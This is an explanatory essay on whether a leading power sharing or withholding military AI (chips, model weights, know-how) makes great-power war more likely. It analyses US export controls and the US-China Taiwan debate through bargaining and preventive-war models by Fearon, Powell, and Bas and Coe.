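# Sharing or Withholding Military AI: Which Makes War Between Great Powers More Likely?

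## What sharing, withholding and preventive war mean

Military AI is the use of artificial intelligence in weapons, intelligence work, cyber operations, war planning and weapons research. The United States has the most capable systems, followed by China. Policymakers and scholars disagree about how much of this technology a leading state should let its rival have. Part of the disagreement is about war, since some expect a rival to become dangerous once it has the technology and others expect this to happen if it has to go without.

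Suppose state L, the leader, is ahead of state R, the laggard, in military AI, and L must decide what R may have. Sharing means letting R have chips, models, know-how, safety methods or weapons, whether by gift, sale or treaty, or just by having no controls. Withholding means keeping these things from R through export controls, secrecy or security measures. L's choice doesn't fully determine what R ends up with, because R can also steal the technology or develop its own. Diffusion means the technology's spread to a state that lacked it, by any route.

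If L shares, R's forces improve, and R may start a war over a disputed island because it now thinks it can win a war it would have lost before. Or L may see its lead shrinking, conclude that it would do better in a war now than in ten years, and attack first. If L withholds, R's leaders may expect that they will eventually be unable to refuse anything L demands, and attack while they still can. Or R may wait, and L, by then far ahead, may take by force what it could not have taken before. So either state could start a war whether L shares or withholds. Peace is also possible either way, since sharing may convince R that L does not mean to dominate it, and withholding may leave R too weak to think of fighting.

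*AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, describes a similar pair of states. The leader can race ahead or enter an agreement that preserves rough parity. The laggard never catches up, and can either try to cripple the leader's AI programme or wait. If the gains from AI arrive gradually, the laggard loses more by attacking than by living with its inferiority, but if a small lead abruptly becomes decisive, it may lose more by waiting. The leader wants to stay ahead in both cases because AI also brings benefits outside defence. The paper leaves out cases in which the leader attacks. It also treats parity as something the leader can simply choose, though in practice the leader would have to find particular things to hand over.

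### What a leader has to share

Chips are the easiest of these things to control because they are physical objects that have to cross a border. The largest AI models run on specialised chips in data centres. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security licenses exports of these chips. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026), but the restrictions change. In January 2026 the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China and Macau.

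WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes remote access as using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting it. The Bureau had earlier advised that selling computing capacity this way fell outside the export rules. Since 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, in any country, that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other states. Whether a customer rents or buys matters to L, because it can cut off a rental but cannot recall a chip it has sold.

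Withholding chips achieves less if R can make its own, so L may also withhold the tools that make them. L's government only partly controls the supply of these tools, because other countries sell them too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) revised American restrictions on this equipment in December 2024. Bills before the Senate would compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions.

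Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. They are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. A January 2025 rule barred exports of the most powerful models' weights to China and Russia, though Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes that it exempted open-weight models, whose developers publish the file for anyone to download. The November 2026 rule removed the control on weights. The choice between publishing a model, selling access to it and keeping it private therefore lies mostly with the company that trained it.

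Research know-how, meaning the methods and small tricks of training, is even harder to control because it is held in internal documents and in the heads of employees who can change jobs. A government can classify some of it, but this kind of secrecy tends not to last. British signals intelligence discovered public-key cryptography, now a foundation of internet security, and kept it secret for years before outside researchers worked it out and published it. Pruet and colleagues use the case to argue that a clever enough person or a good enough AI can discover technical secrets without stealing anything, unlike secrets about people's plans.

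Safety methods are techniques for making an AI system do what its developers intend and for testing whether it does. AI developers hold much of this knowledge. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) favour collaboration on safety methods, even between rivals, because whoever first deploys superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) would then be more likely to know how to control it. There is a separate dispute about whether the same methods would help R build stronger weapons.

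L's government has far more control over finished military systems, such as an autonomous drone or a targeting program, than over model weights. L's armed forces own these systems or contract for them, and the government alone decides who else may have them.

The division between state and company is unusual for a technology this important militarily. Pruet and colleagues cite an estimate that private AI investment in the United States exceeded $100 billion in 2024, and the largest cloud companies were spending several times that on computing infrastructure in 2025. The Defense Department's budget for research, development, testing and evaluation in 2025 was about $140 billion. "L decides" is therefore shorthand for decisions split between L's government and its companies. The government can promise R a shipment of chips, but it may have no power to promise a model, and a company can give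 R a model that the government would rather withhold.

### Words for war and for power

A preventive war is one that a state begins now because it expects to be weaker later. Levy, in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, traces the motive to leaders' belief that their power is declining relative to a rising adversary's, and to their fear of what follows. Levy links its strength to factors including the expected speed of the decline, the size of the eventual gap and the likelihood of a later war. The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 had started this way. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) quotes Taylor but makes a weaker claim, that preventive motives seem more common and more important than pre-emptive ones. A preventive attack is a strike, sabotage or cyberattack meant to stop a rival's programme, and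 it may fall well short of war. For example, the United States and Israel used the Stuxnet worm to wreck Iranian centrifuges in the late 2000s.

A pre-emptive attack responds to a more immediate fear, that the other side is about to strike. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff to enforce the peace, neither can trust it. Repeated dealings do not help as they do in trade, because a gunslinger who trusts wrongly once is dead. Writers on AI often confuse pre-emptive and preventive war. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* uses "pre-emptive war" for a war to stop a rival from reaching superintelligence, which would be preventive by the usual definitions.

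The security dilemma arises when one state's steps to protect itself make another less safe, so both arm. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) contrasts this with a householder who puts bars on the windows, which alarms only burglars. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade. When Germany built its own fleet, Britain saw it as a threat to British shores. In the AI case, L might build a system to find weaknesses in its own networks, and R would notice that the system can also find weaknesses in R's.

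A commitment problem differs from the security dilemma, though the two often occur together. The security dilemma arises from doubt about what the other side wants now or will want later. Fearon shows that a bargain can fail even when both sides know each other's aims perfectly and those aims never change. A state that will be stronger tomorrow cannot bind itself today not to use its greater strength, so its rival may reject terms that would suit both if anyone could enforce them. L might sincerely offer R a fair share of the wealth that advanced AI creates, but R would still have to ask what would hold L to the offer once R could no longer resist. Changes of government make the problem worse because, as Jervis observes, leaders cannot bind their successors.

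A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival and keep that position. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949 is sometimes cited as an example, though a doubtful one, because the United States had few bombs at first and the Soviet Union did not give way. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* puts the chance at more than half that a country which alone develops superintelligence would gain such an advantage, through runaway economic growth, new weapons or the defeat of its rivals' nuclear forces. This estimate is one writer's judgement and is not based on a calculation. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, is more sceptical about the advantage from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches humans at most cognitive tasks. It says a state with AGI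 would still need to turn it into wealth and weapons at a tolerable cost, which could sometimes prove unworkable.

A second-strike capability consists of nuclear forces that can still retaliate after absorbing a first strike. Missile submarines are the standard example because an attacker has to find them to destroy them. Pruet and colleagues ask what would happen if AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century's progress. It would be fifty years beyond the level expected when the last of the United States' twelve planned Columbia-class submarines retires, and that submarine would not yet have made its first deployment. The speed-up is hypothetical, and whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence at all is disputed.

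### Why AI differs from weapons that states can count

AI is a general-purpose technology, useful for designing drugs and running warehouses as well as for fighting. Earlier general-purpose technologies have moved the balance of power more than most weapons did. The marine chronometer, built for commercial navigation, let European navies reach nations that had been safe from them. A dual-use technology, one with both civilian and military uses, complicates both of L's options. L can hardly withhold only the military uses, so a refusal also slows R's economic growth, and R may well see it as an attempt to keep the country poor. But if L sells R a system for civilian use, R's army may find a use for it.

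AI is also easy to copy. Unlike someone who steals a missile, someone who steals a model's weights can run as many copies as their chips allow. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI systems able to copy themselves could come to outnumber people, which would multiply the leader's strength. They also cite analysts who think espionage would make any such lead short-lived. It could therefore be reasonable for R's leaders to fear permanent defeat and for L's to fear losing their whole lead to one theft.

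Rivals also cannot easily count AI, and this may be the difference that most hinders a bargain. Satellites can photograph missile silos, though even countable weapons can be misrepresented. The Soviet Union is said to have flown the same aircraft over a parade twice to make its air force look larger. Satellites can also photograph data centres, but not the algorithms running inside them. Access to the model itself would not be enough to judge its abilities, because many models now perform better when they have more computing power to reason before they answer, and the extra power may make an otherwise impossible task easy. Pruet and colleagues propose tracking each country's sustained capacity to run models and how quickly it could turn that capacity to national purposes in an emergency. Those figures would measure computing capacity but would not reveal a discovery made inside a data centre,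 which outsiders might have no way to see.

States also have reasons to hide their military capabilities. Before the war of 1904–05, Japan knew that its army was better than Russia supposed. Fearon argues that announcing this would not have convinced the Russians, and that explaining how Japan planned to win might have spoiled the plan. A state that has found a flaw in its rival's military networks faces the same problem, since the rival will repair any flaw it learns about. More openness might narrow such gaps in knowledge, or it might show R that its situation is worse than it had thought.

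Finally, AI, unlike missiles, may speed its own development. AI systems already help engineers to write the software for their successors, and if each generation makes the next one arrive sooner, progress could accelerate sharply in what researchers call an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages may already be visible. They also report the sceptics' reply that new ideas still have to pass through procurement, production and daily practice, all of which are slow. If AI does speed its own development, a lead of a few months could widen by itself, and R would have less time in which an attack could still make a difference, and might not know how much. CNAS divides the contest into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is on the verge of it, one has it, and both have it. It warns that the phases could blur together if nobody can observe when AGI arrives.

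There are five main positions on L's choice. The first is that sharing makes war more likely by equipping R to fight, while a clear lead deters R from trying. The second is that withholding leads R to attack before L's lead makes resistance impossible. The third goes further and holds that sharing helps keep the peace by reassuring R and giving it a stake in the arrangement. The fourth is that nuclear weapons deter war between great powers whether or not L shares. The fifth is that L should keep its lead but give R guarantees about how it will use that lead.

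## How a coming shift in military power can make war rational

All five positions assume that states weigh war against peace and sometimes have a reason to prefer war. But that reason doesn't fully explain a war, because both sides lose things by fighting that a deal would save. If L and R could foresee roughly how a war over an island would end, they could divide the island's value to match that outcome and keep the ships, soldiers and money they would have lost. Theorists of bargaining therefore ask what stops calculating states from making such a deal.

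### Why states may fight when both would gain from a deal

Fearon illustrates the puzzle with two people dividing $100. They can agree on a split and keep it, or they can fight, which costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the $100. A fight is worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, suppose state A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost the two sides cA and cB, measured as shares of the stake. Both prefer peace at any division that gives A between p − cA and p + cB. This interval is called the bargaining range, and its width is cA + cB.

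Fearon assumes that leaders don't enjoy gambling with their countries and that the stake is divisible. Some stakes, such as a throne, look indivisible, but states can compensate each other with money or with concessions elsewhere, and Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate building contracts. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) argues that a lottery for even an indivisible prize could give both states the same odds as a war without the destruction, but that nobody can make the loser accept the result.

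Fearon's first explanation for why states fail to settle is private information. If both people in the $100 example are certain of winning, a fight is worth $80 to each, and no split can give both of them that much. Two rational states with the same facts should agree on the odds, so if they disagree, at least one must know something the other doesn't. That state could reveal what it knows, but weak states also gain from seeming strong, so its rival has little reason to believe it. In a simple bargaining game, Fearon shows that statements a state can make without risking or giving up anything leave the risk of war unchanged. To be believed, a state may have to do something that itself risks war.

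Better information doesn't always make war less likely. In Powell's example, British leaders for much of the 1930s did not know how far Hitler's ambitions went, and they made concessions in the hope of satisfying him. As they learned more, they became surer that he wanted more than they would ever give. Fearon knows of no clear case in which leaders concluded from an opponent's firmness in a crisis that they would probably lose a war, although leaders often revise their view of how willing the opponent is to fight. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, accepts his conditions as necessary but not sufficient for war, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin came up heads.

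Fearon's second explanation is the commitment problem. Suppose state A's chance of winning a war against state B will rise next year and stay higher. B can fight now at better odds, or accept peace and face larger demands from then on. Since A cannot commit to limiting its later demands, the most it can give B is everything in dispute this year. If B stands to lose more than that over all the later years, it attacks. B may do so even if it doesn't expect an invasion, because it fears, in Fearon's words, "the peace it will have to accept after the rival has grown stronger". Similarly, R might attack L without believing that L would ever invade, if R thought that L's AI would let L dictate terms on trade or Taiwan.

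Fearon doubts that the motive to fight before a rival grows stronger often causes a war by itself. German leaders feared the growth of Russian power before 1914, but in July of that year they seem to have hoped that Russia would stay out. Their fear made them more willing to risk war with Russia.

### How large and how fast a shift has to be

Under Powell's general condition, such a bargain fails and war follows if the amount one state could secure by fighting grows in a single period by more than the surplus that peace saves. This surplus is the difference between the whole stake and the total the two states could secure by fighting, which is smaller because war destroys part of the stake. For very patient states, if war destroys a share d of the stake, bargaining fails once one side's chance of victory jumps by more than d/(1 − d). A jump of more than 25 percentage points is therefore enough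 if war would destroy a fifth of the stake, but no jump is large enough if it would destroy half.

The same total growth in power may not lead to war if it is spread over many periods, because the rising state can then compensate the declining state for each small shift as it comes. It therefore matters a lot whether AI improves military power gradually or all at once.

Powell applies the condition to concessions that make the recipient stronger, such as the surrender of a mountain pass. Sharing military AI is one such concession, because the chips R gets in a deal also strengthen its forces and let it ask for more. In an earlier model of Fearon's that Powell analyses, the states never fight as long as each concession shifts power only slightly. The receiving state does well out of the series of deals, but the other state is never better off fighting than making the next concession. Powell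 finds that the states fight only if a single concession shifts power by a large amount, again at least d/(1 − d). L might therefore be able to sell R chips in small lots without provoking a war, but not to hand over a single system that would transform R's forces.

Powell also describes how war can happen without a shift in power. Deterrence costs money every year, and a state may come to prefer fighting one war to eliminate its rival over paying for deterrence forever. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to Secretary of State Dulles that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely could drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. A long AI race could put L or R in the same position. Leaders may also choose a war that is bad for their country if they expect victory to keep them in office.

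### A technology that may or may not spread

In Fearon's model of preventive war, both states know when power will shift. But L does not know whether or when R will catch up in AI. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) models bargaining under this kind of uncertainty.

Two states, A and B, divide a stake worth 1 in each of infinitely many periods. Each period, one state makes an offer, and the other can accept it, keep the existing division or go to war. War ends the bargaining and gives the winner the whole stake permanently, while both sides bear their costs, cA and cB, in every period from then on. If there is no war, a state that lacks the new military technology acquires it with some probability before the next period.

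The balance of power is A's probability of winning a war, and it depends on who has the technology:

- p00: neither state has it
- p10: only A has it
- p01: only B has it
- p11: both have it

The chance that a state acquires the technology in a given period is λ. Once one state has it, the other is at least as likely to get it as before, because it now knows the technology can be built and can spy on the first. The discount factor, δ, measures patience. A state with δ = 0.95 values a gain next period at 95% of the same gain now.

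Bas and Coe solve the model backwards, starting from when both states have the technology. Neither state's technology can change after that, so the states adjust the division at most once and never fight. With p11 = 0.5 and war costs of 0.1 for each state, A's share ends up between 0.4 and 0.6.

### The leader's reason to attack

Now suppose that L has the technology and R doesn't, so that L is A and R is B. R will get more of the stake if it acquires the technology, and it cannot bind itself to refuse the extra. The best it can do is give L everything until then. By Proposition 2, L attacks if even this is too little:

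p10 − cA + [δ/(1 − δ)] × λ × (p10 − p11) > 1 + [δ/(1 − δ)] × λ × (cA + cB)

Suppose p10 = 0.9, p11 = 0.5, costs are 0.1 each and the discount factor δ is 0.95, so δ/(1 − δ) = 19. The left side is then 0.8 + 7.6λ and the right side is 1 + 3.8λ. L attacks if 3.8λ > 0.2, which means that λ, R's chance of acquiring the technology, is above about 5.3% per period.

In the last inequality, 0.2 is what L gains by waiting one period, since R can offer it the whole stake, worth 1, while a war is worth an average of 0.8 per period after costs. The other number, 3.8, is what L would lose in present value if R got the technology in the meantime, which happens with probability λ. L's expected loss from waiting equals its gain when λ is 5.3%.

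The threshold is very sensitive to the cost of war.

| Cost of war to each state, per period | L attacks if R's chance per period is above |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.6% |
| 0.10 | 5.3% |
| 0.15 | 13.2% |
| 0.20 | (L never attacks) |

If war costs each side 0.2, the total cost equals the whole shift in power from 0.9 to 0.5, so L would not attack even if R were certain to acquire the technology next period. Unlike in the simpler models, where a large enough shift is sufficient for war, the shift here must be both larger than the combined costs and likely enough.

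If a period is a year, a 5.3% chance per period means that R would take 19 years on average to acquire the technology, yet L would attack at any higher chance. L would attack at such low chances because it is patient, the technology would raise R's chance of winning from 50% to 90%, and a victory would be permanent. With a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold rises to about 11%, so the model is more useful for identifying which considerations matter than for judging when a rival has become too dangerous.

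### Why the leader waits and the laggard hides its progress

A research programme usually comes closer to success as it goes on, so R's chance of success may rise over time. Proposition 4 covers the case where it rises for a while and then levels off. If the shift in power is larger than the total cost of war, L has more reason to attack as R's chance rises. L may therefore wait while R is far from success and attack later.

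Suppose R's chance of acquiring the technology is 1% in the first period and rises by one percentage point each period. With the original costs of 0.1 each, L would wait for five periods and attack in the sixth, when the chance reaches 6%. R would have about a 14% chance of acquiring the technology before the attack. Bas and Coe call a laggard that does so lucky. They apply the model to the Musket Wars in New Zealand, the end of the American atomic monopoly and the Six-Day War of 1967.

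This gives R a strong reason to hide its progress. If L could see everything, it could wait to attack until R was one step from success. If L sees nothing, it has to guess when R will succeed, based on its own experience and what it knows of R's scientists. The harder the technology is to develop, the wider the range of years in which L will think R might succeed, so no single year will look especially dangerous. L may never feel any urgency, or may feel it only after R has succeeded.

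R cannot get the same result by announcing that its progress is slow, because it would say so even if its progress were fast. Inspections are different because L can check what they find. A laggard whose progress is slow may eventually have to admit inspectors to avoid an attack, while one that is close to success will want to keep them out for as long as it can. Refusing inspections could therefore alarm L, though R might have other reasons to refuse, such as protecting its commercial secrets.

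### The laggard's reason to attack first

In the cases so far, R never starts the war, because it expects its position to improve. R has a motive to attack at an earlier stage, when neither state has the technology but L is more likely to get it. In Proposition 5, which covers this stage, A is the state that expects its position to worsen, so A is now R, and p is R's chance of winning.

The expected shift in power, Δp, adds up the possible changes in A's chance of winning next period, weighted by their likelihood:

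Δp = λA(1 − λB)(p10 − p00) + (1 − λA)λB(p01 − p00) + λAλB(p11 − p00)

If Δp is zero or negative, A attacks when

p00 − cA − [δ/(1 − δ)] × Δp > 1 + δS

S is how much better off A can expect to be living in peace after a shift than fighting at that point. If a war is coming anyway, S is zero.

Let p00 = 0.5 and p01 = 0.1. L has a 10% chance per period of acquiring the technology, and R has no chance of getting it first. The costs and discount factor are still 0.1 and 0.95. The expected shift is 0.1 × (0.1 − 0.5) = −0.04. The left side is 0.5 − 0.1 + 19 × 0.04 = 1.16.

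The right side depends on what R thinks L will do with its new power. If R expects L to attack, S is zero, the right side is 1 and R attacks now. If R expects a peaceful settlement, it could gain as much as 4 in present value by avoiding a war at that stage. With a 10% chance of reaching that stage, S is 0.4 and the right side is 1.38, so R stays at peace. Fighting now is worth a total of 8 to R, while the best peace L can offer is worth about 6.9 if it ends in an attack and about 9.5 if it doesn't.

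L's later choice depends on R's prospects of catching up. If p11 is again 0.5, L will attack after acquiring the technology only if R's chance of copying it exceeds the same 5.3% per period. If the chance is lower, L will leave R alone, so R has no need to attack now. If it is higher, L would fight to keep its monopoly, and R, foreseeing this, would attack first. So in this example, R's fear of L depends on whether L fears that R will catch up, and controls that slow R down but leave its chance of copying the technology above 5.3% per period could give both a motive for war.

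Whether R expects a later war affects its decision to attack only when L's chance of getting the technology is between about 8% and 16% per period. Below that range, R does not attack even if it expects war, and above it, R attacks even if it expects peace. Peace in the model can also be very unequal, because R keeps at most a fifth of the stake once L alone has the technology. To get R to accept that prospect, L would have to let R have at least 78% of the stake until then. It is hard to imagine the United States or China conceding that much.

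The danger disappears if neither state expects to gain on the other. Suppose a treaty ensures that both can acquire the technology only at the same time, and suppose p11 = p00. The published formula treats the two states' chances as independent, so the single chance of joint acquisition has to replace its three terms. The expected shift is then zero, the left side falls to 0.4 and there is no war. Equal but separate chances of being first have the same effect in a symmetrical contest. Joint acquisition also avoids the dangerous stage in which only one state has the technology.

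Bas and Coe find parameter values that produce every combination of war and peace across the stages. In one example, one state has a 25% chance per period of getting the technology and the other has a 1% chance. War breaks out before either has it, even though they would have stayed at peace if either had acquired it. The period when only one state has the technology is therefore not always the most dangerous.

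They add that war at this early stage requires some confidence about what the technology will do. Most new technologies change the balance of power only a little, so states that don't know what is coming will usually expect a modest shift. With AI, governments can see what present systems do, but they disagree about whether superintelligence is near and how much military power it would bring. A government convinced that a large shift is coming may be ready to fight over it, even if that belief is wrong.

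### Whose fear a transfer would raise

In this model, the technology spreads only by chance. Neither state can speed up or slow down its spread, or give the technology away. Bas and Coe defend this assumption for technologies that are well worth their cost and that states can't limit by agreement because they can't monitor each other. The assumption is a reasonable simplification for theft and for R's own research, but not for sharing, because L chooses whether to share.

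Sharing the technology changes which side has reason to fear. In Proposition 2, L attacks to avoid losing its monopoly. A government that shares has accepted that loss, and if it changes its mind before the transfer is complete, it can stop delivering, which harms it much less than a war would. Sharing still leaves L with a worse settlement. With the numbers used here, its share falls from at least 0.8 to between 0.4 and 0.6. L would accept this only in return for something, such as relief from the danger of an attack by R.

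But L's government does not own most of the AI technology that R wants. If a company publishes a powerful AI model against the government's wishes, R's gain is as much outside the government's control as the chance events in the formal model, so Proposition 2 applies. Politicians who opposed a transfer and later come to power may similarly see it as outside their control.

R's other rivals may have more to fear than L does. A neighbour of R would face a stronger R without having had any say in the transfer. Bas and Coe conclude that merely opening talks about such a transfer may lead the recipient's enemy to attack before the weapons arrive. This risk grows with the supplier's technological superiority, because its weapons would change the local balance more.

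Sharing can also give R itself a motive for war if R expects the sharing to end. According to Bas and Coe, a client that falls out with its supplier may decide to fight while its advantage lasts. If R's forces depended on computing power rented from L's companies, any serious quarrel with L could create this motive. A sale would not, because L cannot take back chips it has sold, but L would also be unable to reverse the shift in power.

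Bas and Coe advise suppliers to change the quantity and quality of their transfers slowly, to conceal coming changes from the state they would hurt, and to match what the other side's supplier provides. The advice to change slowly is consistent with Powell's result on small concessions. Concealment is less suited to AI, because a transfer meant to reassure R has to be visible to R, and R's neighbours would probably hear of it too.

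Withholding acts on the model's probabilities more directly, but its effect depends on the stage. After L has a decisive technology, controls that keep it from R reduce L's motive for preventive war. Before then, the same controls make R less likely to get the technology first, so R expects a worse shift in power and has a stronger motive for preventive war. The current stage depends on which technology is meant. L already has today's military AI, though it hardly gives L a nine-in-ten chance of winning a war against another great power. If the technology is superintelligence, neither state has it yet.

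AI also improves repeatedly, while the main model has a single technology that each state either has or lacks. In an appendix, Bas and Coe simulate a series of technologies, each of which changes the balance of power. When these changes come more often, both states keep the peace over a narrower range of balances, because a state in an unusually strong position expects to lose it soon. Rapid progress in AI could therefore make war more likely even if it favoured neither side in the long run.

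### When states choose to arm and can hide it

R's gains in power depend partly on its own decision to invest in them. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from such military investments. If L can see the investment perfectly, the threat of a preventive war deters R from making it, and there is peace. If R can hide the investment, it may be tempted to complete the programme before L can stop it. Because L knows this, it may attack without conclusive evidence that R is arming.

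R is tempted to arm only if arming is worth more than it costs. L considers attacking only if the resulting shift in power also exceeds the cost of a preventive war. Debs and Monteiro's *Online Appendix* (2016) states both conditions formally, along with a third on how informative L's signal of R's activity is. War therefore requires uncertainty in this model, whereas in Fearon's model of preventive war it can occur even when both states know everything.

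Secrecy seems to have opposite effects in the two theories because L is unsure of different things. In *Arms Diffusion and War*, L knows that R is trying but not how close it is to succeeding, and secrecy makes L less likely to attack. In *Known Unknowns*, L does not know whether R is trying, and secrecy can bring on an attack. The United States and China each know that the other is pursuing advanced AI, so *Arms Diffusion and War* fits the general race better. *Known Unknowns* fits a secret project within that race, such as an attempt to use AI to find an opponent's missile submarines.

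Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, combine the two kinds of uncertainty. One state can choose to invest in a nuclear weapons programme, and the other sees its efforts and progress only imperfectly. Unless they reach a deal, the watching state waits until success seems imminent and then attacks. Because its estimate may be wrong, the weapon sometimes arrives as a surprise, and sometimes the watching state fights a war over a programme that was further from success than it believed. Bas and Coe prove that, as in the earlier model, there is no war once the investing state has the weapon. They report that the progress of nuclear programmes, and intelligence estimates of that progress, explain the character and outcome of most historical encounters between a state seeking the bomb and a potential attacker.

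More surprisingly, in the 2016 model, delaying a nuclear programme or monitoring it better may encourage a state to pursue one. The threshold in the 2012 model suggests one reason delay could do this. If export controls keep R's chance of success below the level at which L would attack, R can continue its programme more safely. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* extends the warning to sabotage and missile defence, and reports Bas and Coe's conclusion that a policy that discourages one state may encourage another. L would therefore need to know how R weighs the value of the technology against the risk of attack.

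## The argument that sharing invites war and a lead prevents it

People who want to keep America's best AI from China think Chinese leaders want Taiwan enough to fight for it and hold back mainly because they might lose. The economics blogger Noah Smith makes this argument plainly in *America's chip export controls are working* (2026).

### How a lead could deter an attack

China can build more weapons than the United States, so Smith thinks the main way China could lose is in a short, limited war that the United States won through better technology. Xi Jinping would lose power, and possibly his life, if China were defeated, so an American lead in AI gives him a reason to put off an attack. Smith admits that it isn't clear how armed forces would use language models, but suggests they might use them to coordinate swarms of drones or to hack on a large scale.

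Suppose that Xi thinks defeat would be twice as bad as victory would be good. An attack then makes sense to him only if he puts the chance of victory above two-thirds. An American lead that lowered his estimate from 75% to 60% would prevent an attack, and giving that lead away would make an attack worthwhile again. But a lead that lowered his estimate from 95% to 80% would not stop him, and if his estimate was only 50% without the lead, he would not attack anyway. Because his decision depends on his estimate rather than the true odds, a lead in a secret military use of AI would deter him only if China suspected that it existed.

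The lead that Smith wants to protect is mostly in computing power. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, could sell its H200 chip to China. Smith quotes an estimate of the effect by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. With no exports or smuggling, chips made in 2026 would give the United States 21 to 49 times as much new AI computing power as China. Unrestricted H200 sales would cut that to between 1.2 and 6.7 times as much, depending partly on how many chips China bought. There is no accepted way to convert this difference into odds of winning a war over Taiwan.

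Other opponents of the sales say less about how a lead prevents war. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a think tank, told a House committee in January 2026 that H200s would help China with nuclear weapons, cyber warfare and autonomous drones. FDD's *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026) compares the sales to selling China the propulsion systems that keep American nuclear submarines quiet. In a 2025 letter to the Commerce Secretary, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wrote that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing power and should preserve and expand its advantage. The letter doesn't discuss war. An earlier plan, in the committee's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI*, would limit China's total AI computing power to 10% of America's. Asia Society's *America's Technology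 Siege Is Working* argues for maintaining and reinforcing the controls.

Smith's argument requires only enough of an advantage to make China doubt that it would win a war over Taiwan. Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg want a larger one. In a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), they urge the United States to deny AI capability to China and its allies "as broadly as possible", and to develop AI as fast as it can to keep "technical overmatch and escalation dominance". Escalation dominance means being able to prevail at whatever level of violence a conflict reaches. A United States with that ability would deter more kinds of attack, but it could also threaten China over many things besides Taiwan.

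### How a transfer could start a war

Smith fears that the recipient will become strong enough to fight. In this scenario, China buys H200 chips, its companies train better models, and its armed forces use those models to direct drones and find weaknesses in American networks. Xi then concludes that China could take Taiwan before the United States could stop it.

How soon this could happen depends on how quickly armed forces adopt new models. The AI company Anthropic argues in *2028* (2026) that a government could take only weeks to field a new capability for targeting or for finding software flaws. In that case, losing a one-year lead could matter a great deal. If adoption takes years, as sceptics expect, selling chips would not soon change the military balance around Taiwan. But a one-year lead would also do little to deter China, because China would catch up before the United States had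 fielded its better models.

A transfer could also lead a third state to attack the recipient, a danger that Bas and Coe identify in their work on arms transfers but that Smith, FDD and Dodge and Hochberg don't discuss. Few states would dare to attack a nuclear power such as China, but China might pass the technology on. According to the House Select Committee on China, China has repeatedly supplied Russia and Iran with its technology and weapons, and Iran would be eager to use Chinese AI. Moolenaar worries that these states would attack America's partners. But Israel, which has already attacked Iran's nuclear programme, might also strike Iran before Iranian forces had learned to use a new system. This would become a war between great powers only if China or Russia came to Iran's defence, so it is a weaker argument against sharing with China than the danger to Taiwan.

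The United States might also regret the transfer and use force to undo it. One president allows the sales, and Chinese companies install the chips. A later president, or the same one after an alarming Chinese advance, decides that the models trained on those chips are a threat. Stopping further deliveries would not remove the chips already in China, so the president orders a cyberattack or a strike on the data centres, and China retaliates.

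Regret of this kind is quite likely, given how often American policy changes. The Trump administration loosened its licensing policy for some chips in January 2026. By June it had blocked sales of controlled chips to Chinese companies outside mainland China, which Moolenaar welcomed in a House Select Committee on China statement (2026). The administration did this by changing the export rules, but a president would have more reason to consider force if the technology already in China seemed too dangerous to leave there.

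### What a leader cannot take back

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared several kinds of transfer in an interview with ChinaTalk soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. He was least worried about renting out chips, although a customer that is cut off keeps any model it has already trained. Selling chips worried him more because the buyer can keep training new models. He was even more worried about transferring chipmaking equipment and factories, which would let China keep producing chips.

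Knowledge is harder still to withdraw, because a supplier cannot make engineers forget what they have learned. Dodge and Hochberg's paper gives the example of Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share nuclear materials and expertise for peaceful purposes. It says that technology and trained people from such arrangements "occasionally ended up" in nuclear weapons programmes. A note in the paper discloses that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing this example. Most countries that received such help never built a bomb, so the example shows that a supplier can lose control of what it teaches, but not that recipients will usually turn it into weapons.

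In a more recent case, Nvidia gave DeepSeek technical support for an AI model that the Chinese military later used, according to a letter from Moolenaar that the House Select Committee on China published in January 2026. Nvidia could not take back that advice even if it stopped helping DeepSeek.

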